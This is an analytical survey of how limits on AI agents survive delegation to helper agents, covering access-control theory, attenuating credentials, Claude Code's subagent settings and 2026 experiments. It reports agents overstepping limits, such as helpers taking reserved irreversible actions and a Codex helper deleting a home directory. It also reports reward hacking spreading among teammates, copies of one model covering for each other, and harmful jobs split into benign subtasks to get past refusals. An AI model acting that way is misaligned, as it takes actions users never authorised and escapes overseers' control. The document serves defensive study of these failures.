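Contract theory depends on a subcontractor having interests of their own, property to lose, and legal responsibility for what they do, as a human does. Bonuses and fines work because the subcontractor wants money and has some to lose. An AI helper may have no use for money and nothing that a court could take. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) makes the related point that a contract is an incentive for any agent only if the agent's policy can respond to it. The paper therefore proposes measuring how much an agent's behaviour changes with the contract, instead of assuming, as most models do, that the agent will respond optimally.

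This makes the third of Mookherjee's conditions hard to meet. The fee in the parts example works only if the contractor can pay 1.20 and accept a likely loss. A company that operates an AI agent could pay the fee or put down a deposit, and would then have a reason to restrain the agent and its helpers. But the incentive would apply to the company, which would still need a way to control the agent.

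Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also discuss how human agents arrive with their own goals, while designers choose the goals of an AI system. In principle, this means nobody has to pay the system to cooperate, but in practice its reward function always differs somewhat from what people want, which gives it a conflict of interest with them much like an employee's. A maker that chooses its helper's goals has the same advantage over the helper that designers have over an AI system, but people benefit from it only if the maker's goals match theirs.

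Aghion and Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the capacity to get one's choice carried out. Formal authority matters less in a chain of delegation because people can't use their right to stop a helper if they don't know the helper exists. Human subcontractors are easier to find, since they usually send invoices and can give evidence in court.

Software makes some of the theory's conditions easier to satisfy. A company can record every instruction an orchestrator gives and every token a helper uses, which few employers could do with people. It can also require the orchestrator to accept its terms before contacting any helper. If the records are complete, the first two of Mookherjee's conditions may hold better for AI agents than for building firms.

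Collusion may be harder to prevent. In Tirole's model, it depends on hidden payments or favours, and he argues that long relationships make such deals easier to enforce. Organisations can respond by using outside consultants or moving officials between posts. Starting a new helper for every task may not offer the same protection if the orchestrator and the helper are copies of one model with the same goal, because they may cover for each other without any payment or ever having met.

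## Permissions and budgets enforced outside the agent

A company can place a separate program, which security engineers call a reference monitor, between its agents and the things they act on, such as files, bank accounts and the internet. The program checks each action and blocks any that the rules don't allow. It treats a helper's actions the same way as its maker's. Unlike impact penalties and contracts, it doesn't depend on how an agent weighs its rewards.

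With such a monitor, a ban on an ability can survive delegation, because the monitor limits the helper as well as the maker. Armstrong's ban limited only the maker. If the monitor blocks every transfer out of a particular account, no pair of policies $\pi$ and $\rho$ will move the money, and adding more helpers doesn't change this. Designers don't have to define "helper", because the monitor only has to detect a transfer.

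The ban holds only if every route to the account goes through the monitor and the rules stay strict. Most systems let users and programs grant permissions to each other, and a series of permitted grants may eventually let an agent make the banned transfers.

### Whether a right can leak

*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) represents a computer's permissions as a table. Each row is a subject (a user or a running program), and each column is an object (a file or another subject). The cells list rights such as "read", "write" and "own". A fixed set of commands can change the table. Each command checks for certain rights and then carries out basic operations, which can add or delete a right, or create or destroy a subject or object.

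In one example, a process called Sam creates two files, Code and Data, and so owns both. An owner can give others any right except ownership. Sam lets another process, Joe, execute Code and read Data. Joe can't pass these rights on, because the command for granting them requires ownership.

A right leaks if some sequence of commands puts it in a cell that didn't contain it before. Leaks are often harmless, since even sharing a file counts as a leak. To find the harmful ones, Harrison and colleagues suggest removing the trusted subjects from the table, then testing whether the others could still leak the right.

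They proved that no algorithm can answer this question for every system. The proof uses the table to simulate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each subject represents one cell of the tape and owns the subject for the next cell, which keeps the cells in order. A subject's rights to itself record the symbol in its cell and, if the machine is reading that cell, the machine's state.

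Suppose the machine is in state $q$ and reads an X in the second cell. The second subject then has the rights X and $q$ over itself. If the machine next replaces X with Y, moves left and enters state $p$, the matching command deletes X and $q$, gives the second subject Y, and gives the first subject $p$. When the machine moves past the end of the tape, the command creates a new subject. The right that represents the machine's final state leaks exactly when the machine reaches that state, and no algorithm can predict this for every machine.

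Nayebi's result about successors also relies on the halting problem, but it concerns what an agent will do, whereas Harrison and colleagues' theorem concerns what the rules would allow if every untrusted subject behaved as badly as it could.

The imitation works only if the tape can keep growing. If no command can create anything, there are finitely many possible tables, so an algorithm can check them all. But even with only three rights, four subjects and ten objects, there are 120 possible entries and $2^{120}$ tables, or about $10^{36}$. Harrison and colleagues proved that the problem without creation is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. Every known method for such problems can take impractically long.

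As with Nayebi's result, people can still prove that a particular system is safe. Harrison and colleagues also showed that an algorithm can always decide whether a system is safe if each of its commands performs only one operation. In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li later fixed an error in a proof about these systems and corrected an argument relating two versions of the safety question, but the main undecidability result stands. These systems have little practical use because a command that creates a subject can't also give the creator any rights over it.

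### Restrictions that make the question easier

In the take-grant model, an algorithm can decide in time proportional to the size of the initial system whether a subject could ever obtain a given right, even when creation is unlimited. Bishop's *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model* sets out the model's four rules. A subject with the "take" right over an entity can take any right that entity holds. A subject with the "grant" right over an entity can give it any right the subject holds. Subjects can also create new subjects and objects, with any rights over them, and can give up rights.

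Cooperating subjects can pass rights in both directions along a link that seems to go only one way. Suppose an orchestrator can take rights from its helper, but the helper can't take any from the orchestrator. The helper creates a folder and gives itself the take and grant rights over it. The orchestrator takes the grant right over the folder from the helper, then uses it to give the folder the orchestrator's right to read a secret file. The helper then takes that read right from the folder. Any group of cooperating subjects connected by take or grant links can share all their rights in this way.

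Sandhu's *The Schematic Protection Model* restricts which subjects can create others. Every subject has a permanent type, and the designers list which types can create which. For example, orchestrators might create researchers, researchers might create checkers, and checkers might not create anything. According to *The Typed Access Matrix Model* (Sandhu, 1992), an algorithm can decide whether a system is safe if different types can't create each other in a circle, but no algorithm can do so for arbitrary circles. A subject may also create others of its own type, as long as a new subject never has more rights than its creator. This condition, called attenuation, now appears in many proposals for AI agents.

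For another family of access-control models, Rajkumar and Sandhu's *Safety Decidability for Pre-Authorization Usage Control with Finite Attribute Domains* proves that safety is decidable even with unlimited object creation, if each attribute can take only finitely many values. Before an agent creates its first helper, a designer can therefore choose rules that keep safety decidable however many helpers are created.

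### Credentials that holders can narrow but not widen

Many agents carry a token, a digital credential that specifies what its holder may do on a service. *Attenuating Agent Tokens* (2026), a draft internet standard, points out that these tokens typically allow everything the user may do, not only what the current task requires. A token that lets an agent check flight availability may also let it buy a ticket and charge a company card.

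Each holder of an attenuating token can make a narrower version for a helper, but not a wider one. For example, a user might give a travel agent a token, the travel agent might make one for a booking helper, and the booking helper might make one for a price checker.

| Holder | Permitted actions | Most it may spend | Expires |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Travel agent | Search for and book any flight | $1,000 | 18:00 |
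| Booking helper | Search for and book flights to Lisbon | $400 | 12:00 |
| Price checker | Search for flights to Lisbon | $0 | 10:15 |

If a malicious web page persuades the price checker to buy a ticket, the airline's system refuses the purchase. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) expresses the rule as an intersection. If $K_i$ is the set of actions open to the $i$th member of the chain, the last member may take only the actions in

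$$K^* = K_1 \cap K_2 \cap \dots \cap K_n.$$

Macaroons, one of the older designs, enforce this with a chain of signatures. The service keeps a secret key $K$ and computes the first signature from the key and the token's terms. Anyone who adds a restriction $c$ uses the current signature as the key for the next:

$$s_0 = H(K, \text{terms}), \qquad s_1 = H(s_0, c_1), \qquad s_2 = H(s_1, c_2).$$

The function $H$ is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The travel agent holds $s_0$, the booking helper $s_1$ and the price checker $s_2$. The price checker can add a third restriction, but it can't remove $c_2$ because it can't recover $s_1$. The service checks the chain by recomputing it from $K$. *Agent Delegation Chain* (Asor, 2026) notes the drawback that every service that checks macaroons has to hold the key that creates them. Other designs avoid this by having each delegator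 sign with a private key, so that services can check signatures but not create them.

*An Attenuated Delegation Profile for Automated Agents* (Hassan, 2026) requires a service to check every link in the chain. If the service compared only the last two tokens, the booking helper could write itself a $5,000 limit and pass on a $4,000 one, which would look like a reduction. *SentinelAgent* (2026) also requires each chain to start with a human user and each token to include a digital fingerprint of the one before it.

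Engineers have not settled on a standard. According to *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (2026), the working group for OAuth, a widely used system for granting access to online accounts, began work in June 2026 on agents that act for users. By July, individuals had submitted several dozen drafts on agent identity or delegation. *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026) limits the lifetime of a token and the length of the delegation chain. *Chain Delegation for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adds a record of the whole chain to the token, so an auditor can see who delegated to whom.

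Checking these chains takes little time. *AIP* (2026) reports that its tokens added 2.35 milliseconds, or 0.086% of the total time, to a run in which several agents used Gemini 2.5 Flash. The system rejected all 600 attempted attacks. Only the chained tokens caught agents that exceeded the permitted length of the chain or tried to leave the audit record empty. *InterSAGE* (2026) argues that AIP would not detect a company widening the rights of an agent it operates, because AIP relies on a single issuer. AIP's tests measure how well the tokens enforce their terms, so an agent that does harm within those terms would not count as a failure.

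Tokens can also help with shutdown. Under *AGENTCAP* (2026), a chain is valid only if every token in it is still valid when the service checks it. If the user cancels the travel agent's token, neither helper can use its own, even if both programs keep running. This works even if the user has no list of the helpers, but it requires the service to have up-to-date information about cancelled tokens. Several of the draft standards let a service check a chain without contacting anyone. Such a service might accept a cancelled token until it expires, so short lifetimes matter more.

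### What narrower credentials do not prevent

A token limits only what its holder does with that token. A helper running on a server with a saved password for the company's database could log in with that password, and the token's limits would not apply. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a related problem in which an orchestrator passes on only part of the user's request, and the helper then calls a tool with a credential that identifies the software but not the user. The tool can verify the credential but not whether the user wanted the action.

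A helper may also obtain a wider token from further up its chain. On the mailing list where Niyikiza posted the draft standard, a reviewer, Neil, asked what would stop a helper from reusing one of its makers' tokens, since only the last token seemed to require proof that the sender was its rightful holder. Requiring the same proof for every token would prevent this reuse.

Permissions that are harmless on their own can cause harm when combined. Suppose one helper can read customer records but can't use the internet, and another can use the internet but can't read the records. If both can use a shared notes file, the first can copy the records into it and the second can publish them. Neither helper gains a new right. Bishop analyses the movement of information separately from the movement of rights because a person can learn what is in a document without having permission to open it.

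The intersection rule doesn't help here, because it applies to a single chain of delegation and these helpers are on separate branches. A monitor could track the data as well and block internet access for any agent that has received material from the records. That would also stop a helper from publishing a harmless monthly total, unless somebody approved an exception.

A helper can also persuade an agent with more authority to act for it. For example, a price checker that can't buy tickets can tell the booking helper that the user has approved a purchase. The booking helper then buys the ticket with its own valid token. Security researchers call an agent misused this way a confused deputy. The monitor could block the purchase if the request also carried the price checker's token, since the permissions shared by both tokens would not include purchases. But the booking helper is supposed to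 act on the price checker's findings, and a rule that treated each finding as a request would also block ordinary bookings.

### What Claude Code enforces

According to Anthropic's documentation at the end of November 2026, a helper in its coding agent, Claude Code, inherits the main agent's tools by default, including connections to outside servers, except for a few that Claude Code removes. For instance, helpers generally can't ask the user questions. Helpers that run in the background, as most do by default, get a smaller set of built-in tools. Users can restrict a helper's tools further in the file that defines it.

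Some limits apply to the whole session and others to a single helper.

| Limit | What it covers |
| --- | --- |
| Rules in the user's settings that forbid an action | The main agent and all helpers |
| Usage limits | The main agent and all helpers together |
| List of permitted tools in a helper's definition | That helper |
| Depth of delegation | Three layers below the main agent by default |
| Number of helpers | 20 at once by default, with no limit on the total |

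A helper can have broader rights than its maker. The definition file can connect a helper to servers that the main agent can't use, although restrictions set by an organisation's administrators still apply. If the main agent is in the default permission mode, the file can also give the helper a more permissive one, with some exceptions. Claude can write these files when a user asks it to, and the next helper uses the new definition without a restart. Users therefore have to review the files as carefully as any other permission settings. Before version 2.1.238, Claude Code connected to servers named in a project's definition files without first checking whether the user trusted the folder.

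Removing a tool from a helper doesn't always remove the ability it provided. Anthropic warns that a helper without file-editing and file-writing tools can still change files through Bash, which runs shell commands. To prevent this, the user has to restrict Bash too, for example with a hook, a script that inspects each tool call before it takes effect. Hooks in the user's settings also apply to helpers, so they work like a small reference monitor. Anthropic gives an example hook that lets a helper read a database but blocks any command that would change it. On macOS and Linux, the user has to mark the script as executable, or it fails and blocks nothing.

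The depth limit resembles Sandhu's restriction on types. If each layer counts as a type, a helper can create only helpers of the next type, so no chain of helpers can return to an earlier type. This doesn't make the whole system easy to analyse, because Bash commands can do far more than the commands in Sandhu's model. An agent's definition can list the kinds of helper it may create, but Claude Code ignores the list when the agent runs as a helper. AGENTCAP, by contrast, requires an explicit rule for each type of agent that delegates to another.

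Claude Code's documentation doesn't specify whether stopping a helper also stops the helpers it has created. In an interactive session, a helper doesn't finish until any background helpers it started have finished. When a developer runs Claude Code from a script, a background helper can outlast the helper that created it, and then reports to the main agent. If a user stops a helper, Claude Code blocks messages that Claude sends to restart it, but Claude can restart a helper that it stopped itself. None of this guarantees the group-wide shutdown that Carey and Everitt require.

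### Limits per helper and limits on the group

Suppose that each of 50 helpers has at most a 0.01 probability of failing at something important. If $\delta_i$ is the limit for helper $i$, the probability that none of them fails is at least

$$1 - \sum_{i=1}^{n} \delta_i = 1 - 50 \times 0.01 = 0.5.$$

The probability that none of the 50 helpers fails may be higher than 0.5. If the failures are independent, it is $0.99^{50}$, or about 0.61. If all the helpers fail in exactly the same situations, which is more plausible when they are copies of one model, it is 0.99, but then any failure involves all 50. A designer who doesn't know how the failures are related can guarantee only 0.5, or zero with 100 helpers.

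To guarantee 0.99 for the group of 50, the designer would have to reduce each helper's allowed failure rate to 0.0002. Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 0.01 takes about 300 trials without a failure, while showing that it is below 0.0002 takes about 15,000. If nobody knows how many helpers there will be, the designer can give the first helper half of the total allowance, the second a quarter, and so on. The sum then never exceeds 0.01, but the tenth helper's limit is only about 0.00001.

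Spending limits have the same problem. The travel agent in the earlier example may spend $1,000. If it creates three booking helpers with limits of $400 each, each helper's token allows less spending than the travel agent's, but together they allow $1,200. *Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains* (Asor, 2026) requires only that no token carry more authority than the one before it, and all three tokens meet that requirement. If the helpers buy from different airlines, and each airline checks only the token it receives, no airline will notice if their total spending exceeds $1,000.

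The travel agent could divide its $1,000 among its helpers in shares that add up to no more than the total, as the conservation laws in *Agent Contracts* require. This works without a central record, but if one helper doesn't need its full share, the others can't use the rest unless that helper returns it. Alternatively, all the airlines could check a shared running total before each purchase. The helpers could then use the whole budget, but every purchase would depend on the service that keeps the total. Claude Code's usage limits are shared in this way. Its limit of 20 helpers at once doesn't cap the total number, since an agent could run 200 in ten successive batches of 20.

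Designers can also vary how much authority a helper receives. In *Safe Bilevel Delegation (SBD)*, Sun (2026) proposes that a main agent choose both a helper and a degree of delegation $\alpha$ for each task. At $\alpha = 0$, the helper only makes a recommendation. At $\alpha = 1$, it acts without review. At values in between, the system blends the helper's action with a standard one. This seems to suit adjustable actions, such as allocating an investment portfolio, better than yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to operate on a patient.

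The method has two levels. An outer network looks at the situation $s$ and sets a weight $\lambda(s)$ between 0 and 1, which should be higher when the risk is greater. The inner level then looks for the delegation policy $\pi$ that minimises

$$\lambda(s)\,L_{\text{safety}}(\pi) + \big(1-\lambda(s)\big)\,L_{\text{efficiency}}(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad P(\text{safe}) \ge 1-\delta.$$

The safety loss is the share of delegation decisions that are unsafe under rules supplied by experts. In Sun's medical example, a decision is unsafe if the treatment conflicts with a known allergy, or if $\alpha$ exceeds 0.70 for a patient whose severity score is above 20. A simple way to enforce the second rule is to cap $\alpha$ at 0.70 for those patients.

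The constraint applies to each delegation decision, not to the group. Sun plans to use $\delta = 0.05$, which allows 5% of decisions to be unsafe. After 20 decisions, the guaranteed minimum probability that all were safe is zero. If the decisions were independent, that minimum would be only about 0.36.

Sun's main theorem is that a higher safety weight never leads to a less safe policy. The proof assumes almost exactly this, but a short argument supports it for a single situation. If a higher weight led to a less safe policy, that policy would have to be more efficient, because otherwise the original would still be better. But if the extra efficiency wasn't worth the loss of safety at the lower weight, it can't be worth it at the higher one.

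Sun also divides responsibility along a chain. Each helper's share is the authority it receives minus what it passes on. If the main agent delegates with $\alpha = 0.8$ and the first helper delegates with $\alpha = 0.5$, both helpers have a share of 0.4. According to Sun's lemma, the shares should add up to 1, but here they add up to 0.8. The missing 0.2 is the authority the main agent kept, which the formula leaves out. An investigator who used the formula after an accident would therefore assign no responsibility to the main agent.

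The April 2026 manuscript contains plans for tests with medical, financial and educational data, but no results. Its safety rules also cover only the decision to delegate. If the main agent's choice of helper is acceptable but the helper then carries out the task dangerously, the decision still counts as safe under the framework, so a monitor would have to check the helper's actions as well.

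## What happens to rules that language models pass on in words

Many limits on an AI agent exist only as sentences in its context, with no software permissions to enforce them. For example, a user may tell an orchestrator to draft a letter to a client but not to send it yet. If the orchestrator gives the job to a helper, the limit holds only if it reaches the helper, still reads as a prohibition, and is obeyed. Experiments from 2026 found failures at each of these points.

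### What a helper receives

A helper usually starts with a fresh context. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) describes an orchestrator that directs helpers to write computer-checkable proofs. The orchestrator chooses each helper's role, instructions, background notes, files and model. The helper can't see the orchestrator's conversation, so it works only from what it has received. *Sequential subagents*, a set of lecture slides from UT Austin, recommends telling every helper in writing its objective, expected output, permitted tools and boundaries. In the slides' example, the helper must stop within 12 minutes and must not redesign the software it is inspecting.

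Helper agents often receive their tools automatically, but someone has to write out their limits. In a multi-agent feature that OpenAI offers to developers, all helpers have the same model and tools as the main agent, but each has its own context. The main agent decides how much of its conversation to pass on. OpenAI gives every agent fixed instructions on how to create helpers, exchange messages and share the available slots. These instructions don't tell an agent to pass on the user's limits, though a developer can add one that does. The feature sets no fixed maximum number of layers, so a user's limit may have to be passed on many times.

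Standing rules can also fail to reach a helper agent. Users of Claude Code often keep a project's rules in a file called CLAUDE.md. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), two built-in helpers, Explore and Plan, skip this file to save time. Both can only read, so missing a rule about editing does no harm, but they could open files that the rules say to leave unopened.

*SemaClaw* (2026), which describes a framework for personal agents, notes that delegating in ordinary language is flexible but depends on the orchestrator to specify the task correctly. Even when a limit is copied exactly, the helper may be unable to apply it. In an example from *SARC* (2026), a rule refers to a client's risk profile, so a helper that has received only a tool's description can't check whether an action complies. The SARC framework instead assigns the check to a layer that has the necessary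 information.

### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic trains Claude on *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a description of the values it wants the model to have. The document names three types of principal: Anthropic, operators (the businesses and developers that build on Claude) and users. Whether someone is an operator or a user depends on their role in the conversation, so another AI can be a principal too. When Claude directs helpers that are also instances of Claude, it acts as their operator or user and treats whatever they send back as information, not as orders.

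A helper receives a user's limit as an instruction from the orchestrator, and only if the orchestrator includes it. The few absolute prohibitions in Claude's constitution, such as never helping to create weapons capable of mass casualties, don't depend on the orchestrator because every instance learns them in training. But they restrict only Claude's own actions and don't require it to stop others from causing the same harm. A separate provision asks Claude not to help other AIs, including its own copies, behave unsafely.

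OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version) explicitly requires a model to pass its limits on to any helpers it creates. A model that works independently needs an agreed "scope of autonomy", which covers the goals it may pursue, the side effects the user accepts and the points at which it has to ask. Only the original user or developer can widen this scope. The model may not create helpers, hack or modify itself unless its instructions authorise it. If it does delegate, it has to ensure that its helpers, and their helpers, work within the same scope and respect later changes, including orders to stop. Developers and users can't override these rules.

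Like a flow-down clause in procurement, the rule requires each agent to pass on both the limits and the duty to pass them on. It also covers shutdown. The word "ensure" implies that an agent that creates helpers would have to monitor them as well as instruct them. The phrase "the same scope" is ambiguous for a budget, which could apply to each helper separately or to all of them together. OpenAI acknowledges that its released models don't yet fully follow the document, so experiments are a better guide than the document to what happens in practice.

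### How a limit loses its force

*Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) calls it "constraint drift" when a stated limit weakens as it passes through memory, delegation, messages and tool use. In one example, an instruction not to delete anything outside a particular folder turns into an instruction to clean up irrelevant files. The final answer may look compliant even though an agent broke the limit along the way. The paper argues that software should store important limits separately and check them before each critical action, without relying on agents to remember them.

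*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this weakening by following individual limits through a handoff in 1,296 runs with six model configurations. Each invented office task contained an obstacle that ruled out some action, such as a missing security approval for a document the user wanted to share. One model call read the full record and correctly identified the obstacle. A second call wrote the handoff. A third read the handoff, but not the full policy, and chose an action.

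The researchers varied how the second call wrote the handoff. The table shows the share of handoffs in which the limit no longer worked as a limit and the share of runs that ended in a forbidden action.

| Style of handoff | Limit lost its force | Forbidden action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copies the limit in full | 0% | 0% |
| Leaves the problem for somebody else to settle | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Repeatedly describes the task as low-risk | 76.4% | 33.3% |
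| Folds the limit into an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Summarises over several steps | 97.2% | 31.9% |

A limit could lose its force even when models still passed it on. In one handoff, a model mentioned the missing approval but called it a formality that could wait until after the deadline. The last model acknowledged that the approval was missing and asked to send the document anyway.

In a comparison of handoff styles with 48 runs each, shorter handoffs weakened more of the limits and led to more forbidden actions. Light summaries weakened 25% of the limits but led to no forbidden actions. The style the researchers call "normal" weakened all of the limits, and 54.2% of those runs ended in a forbidden action.

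Sun and colleagues then tried to repair 64 of the handoffs, most of them already damaged, and ran each one through two set-ups. Without repair, 85.2% of the runs ended in a forbidden action. None did after the researchers inserted a full description of the limit: that work had to stop, what was missing, who could supply it and what to do in the meantime. Leaving out only the order to stop raised the rate to 7.0%, while leaving out any one of the other three details kept it at zero.

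In another test, adding only the order to stop reduced the rate of forbidden actions from 81.2% to zero, while adding only the missing requirement reduced it to 73.4%. An orchestrator that has room for only one sentence should state the prohibition rather than the reason for it.

Telling the last model to check for authorisation also reduced forbidden actions in the 64 handoffs, from 85.2% to 1.6%. The handoffs were still damaged, so the danger would have returned if that model had passed the same text to another helper that lacked the instruction.

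These rates indicate how much harm a weakened handoff can do, but not how often handoffs weaken in everyday use. The researchers chose styles likely to weaken the limit. They also had the last model treat the handoff as authoritative and proceed despite a mere caveat. In the multi-step versions, a single model response simulated the whole sequence.

An agent can lose a limit without delegating anything, when software shortens a long context. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) compares runs in which a model has to plan how to undo a failed software release but must not carry out the plan. Two matched runs share their first two steps, which end with a failed safety check, and diverge on the third, after one run has lost the limit. OpenAI's multi-agent feature shortens each agent's context separately, so a helper could lose a limit that the agent that created it still has.

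### How often helpers overstep in ordinary work

In *MasDrift*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often delegation leads to unauthorised acts when nobody is attacking or trying to mislead the system. They wrote 600 tasks in fields such as finance, healthcare and customer support. In each task, the user requests some work and reserves other actions for explicit approval, and the agents have tools for both. For example, an agent asked to draft a referral letter could also fax it. On average, a task has about four required steps and three reserved actions, and 99% of the reserved actions are irreversible.

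The researchers gave these tasks to a single agent, to trees in which supervisors divide the work among helpers, and to networks of agents without a supervisor. They used six model configurations.

| Arrangement | Tasks in which an agent took a reserved action |
| --- | --- |
| Single agent | At most 1% |
| Network of equal agents | 0.6% to 0.8% |
| One level of supervisors | 2.7% |
| Three levels of supervisors | 19.8% |

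The goals survived delegation much better than the limits did. When the number of supervisor levels rose from one to three, the share of tasks completed rose by 4.6 percentage points, but unauthorised actions became about seven times as common. Unlike the intermediaries in Liang's model, an orchestrator that writes in ordinary language can widen the set of permitted actions by leaving out a sentence.

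The rise to 19.8% is steeper than a constant risk at each level would produce. If every level independently had a 2.7% chance of causing a violation, three levels would give $1 - 0.973^3$, or 7.9%. The deeper trees also have eight helpers instead of two. If the risk grew only with the number of helpers, the result would be $1 - 0.973^4$, or 10.4%. If both effects multiplied, it would be 28%. Because 19.8% lies between 10.4% and 28%, the experiment can't separate the effect of depth from that of the number of helpers. Xu and colleagues also caution against attributing the rise to depth alone.

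They also tested two safeguards. One checks every pending tool call against the user's original request. It reduced unauthorised actions in all six model configurations and lowered task completion by 1.6 percentage points overall. The other passes a policy down the chain, and each handoff can only narrow it. It blocked up to 54.5% of the calls that a task required and lowered completion by as much as 36.3 percentage points. Permissions can get lost during delegation, as in Liang's model, and a credential that holders can only narrow will cause a similar problem if one of them narrows it too far.

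A real case from July 2026 resembles these tasks. A user asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to clean up one project folder, and a helper deleted most of the user's home directory. According to Xu and colleagues, OpenAI confirmed the behaviour and traced it to an agent with full access to the file system, which the request had never authorised. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had warned in the system card (the safety report published with a model) for the underlying model, GPT-5.6 Sol, that it could go beyond what a user intended and take destructive actions that a task didn't need. The warning wasn't specific to delegation. The helper may never have received the one-folder limit, or it may have received the limit and ignored it.

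### Harmless parts of a harmful whole

Even when a rule reaches every helper, their combined work may still break it. Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, but a model can judge a request only from the information it receives. If an orchestrator divides a harmful job, each helper may receive only a harmless part.

Suppose a company forbids its agents to reveal who took part in a medical survey in a town of 20,000 people. One helper publishes a participant's neighbourhood, where 400 people live. Another publishes the participant's birthday, which about 55 people in the town share. Neither fact identifies anyone on its own, but only about one person in that neighbourhood will have that birthday. Together the helpers have identified a participant, even though each obeyed the ban as far as it could tell.

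This is weaker than the constraint in Armstrong's theorem, where a ban on gaining an ability still limited what the agent and its helper actually achieved, because the calculation included both of them. A refusal rule bans acts, and each helper applies it only to its own request, so it doesn't limit the joint result. To restore that limit, somebody has to assess the combined result, as an outcome penalty does, or judge each part in light of the original request.

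*Structural Safety Generalisation in Agentic AI Setups*, a paper from a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, tested whether models still recognise a harmful request when it is split across several files. In some conditions, helper agents read the files. Results across the five models and 11 conditions depended heavily on the model. DeepSeek V3.2 had a mean score of 0.591 in one condition with helpers, on a scale where a robust model stays near zero. Gemma 4 31B was noticeably weaker when a single agent read the split request, but scored near zero in every condition with helpers. Qwen3.6-Plus was robust in all 11 conditions.

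Dividing a request among helpers therefore does not defeat every model's refusals. But Gemma's scores are harder to interpret than Qwen's, because a score near zero could mean either that the helpers refused or that they failed to put the parts back together. A more capable model would be less likely to fail at putting them together.

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed a cyber-espionage campaign in which a group it calls GTG-1002 used Claude for much of the work. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes how the operation split its work into subtasks that looked benign and gave them to other instances of Claude. All the instances had the same trained refusals, but these offered little protection when an instance saw only its own subtask. The foundation concludes more generally that safety is often non-compositional, meaning that a group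 of agents can be unsafe even if each is safe alone.

Telling helpers what their work is for would let them refuse in more cases, and would help most when the orchestrator is honest but careless. A malicious user can supply a false purpose, so developers also need to look for patterns across requests, which no single helper can see.

### Cheating that spreads between teammates

An agent may also receive a rule in full, understand it and break it because other agents have broken it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with six commercial models and 20,111 agents. The agents were teammates that had not created one another, so the results don't measure how a rule passes from an agent to the helpers it creates. They are relevant to helpers that work side by side and can see each other's results.

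Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. It was instructed not to tamper with the tests or write code aimed at particular test inputs, and to report a task that it couldn't complete. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass. In most experiments, a shared record contained teammates' earlier solutions, each usually labelled as accepted or rejected.

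| What the agent had seen | Agents that cheated |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing, working alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, after an AI reviewer had judged it | 34% |

The reviewer rejected all but one of the 172 cheats it judged, yet a third of the agents who then saw them in the record still cheated. Vaid suggests two explanations. An "accepted" label may work as permission, and the record shows agents a method that works. The permission can be as slight as one sentence in the instructions. When lone agents' instructions mentioned that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team members who had an empty record and no such sentence.

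In networks of 256 agents, each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and Vaid planted one cheater. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When honest agents posted warnings, the final share was 12%. The cheating didn't carry over to the next problem in these networks, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

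Warnings were much less effective once the system had accepted a cheat. Among agents given the same warning, 20% cheated when a teammate's cheat had no label, and 82% cheated when the record marked it as accepted. An orchestrator that collects its helpers' work in a shared file should therefore check each piece before marking it as accepted.

About 80% of the agents ran on a single model, gpt-5.6-luna, so the exact rates may not apply to other models. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat, and all 84 of its agents that could see an accepted cheat reported the faulty test. But Vaid notes that another research group found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking of models may depend on the setting.

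Cheating has also spread among agents without anyone planting it. *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* (Constantin, 2026) describes an experiment in which Google DeepMind gave 71 mathematical conjectures to 100 Gemini agents and told them not to cheat. One agent found a flaw in the grading software, and the trick spread within 27 minutes. Fourteen percent of the agents cheated, and about a quarter reported the cheating. Vaid adds that the agents that reported it had no tools to stop it.

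In another case, the Cooperative AI Foundation describes agents at OpenAI that used exploits suggested by other agents on a message board. The foundation thinks agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. Exposure may therefore have reinforced an existing tendency. Vaid, by contrast, can attribute the difference to exposure because the experiments varied what agents saw. Anthropic, which has begun to study how agents interact, says it is still very uncertain about how they do so at scale.

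### What helpers with the same weights share

A helper often runs on the same model as the orchestrator that created it, as all helpers do in OpenAI's multi-agent feature. The two then share the same weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, and usually the same trained refusals. These refusals don't depend on what the orchestrator writes. If a model reliably refuses to help with a certain crime, an orchestrator can't get around the refusal simply by asking another instance of the same model to do the whole job.

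One of Xu and colleagues' experiments suggests that the choice of helper model affects how often a team takes reserved actions. A team with a strong model in charge and weaker models as helpers took them in 12.5% of tasks, compared with 0.6% when the strong model filled every role. An orchestrator that delegates to cheaper, weaker models may therefore make reserved actions more likely.

Shared weights do less to preserve limits set by a particular user, because models don't learn those limits in training, such as this user's wish to read a letter before it goes out. In the main *MasDrift* experiment, models that almost never overstepped when they worked alone did so in up to 19.8% of tasks when supervisors delegated the work.

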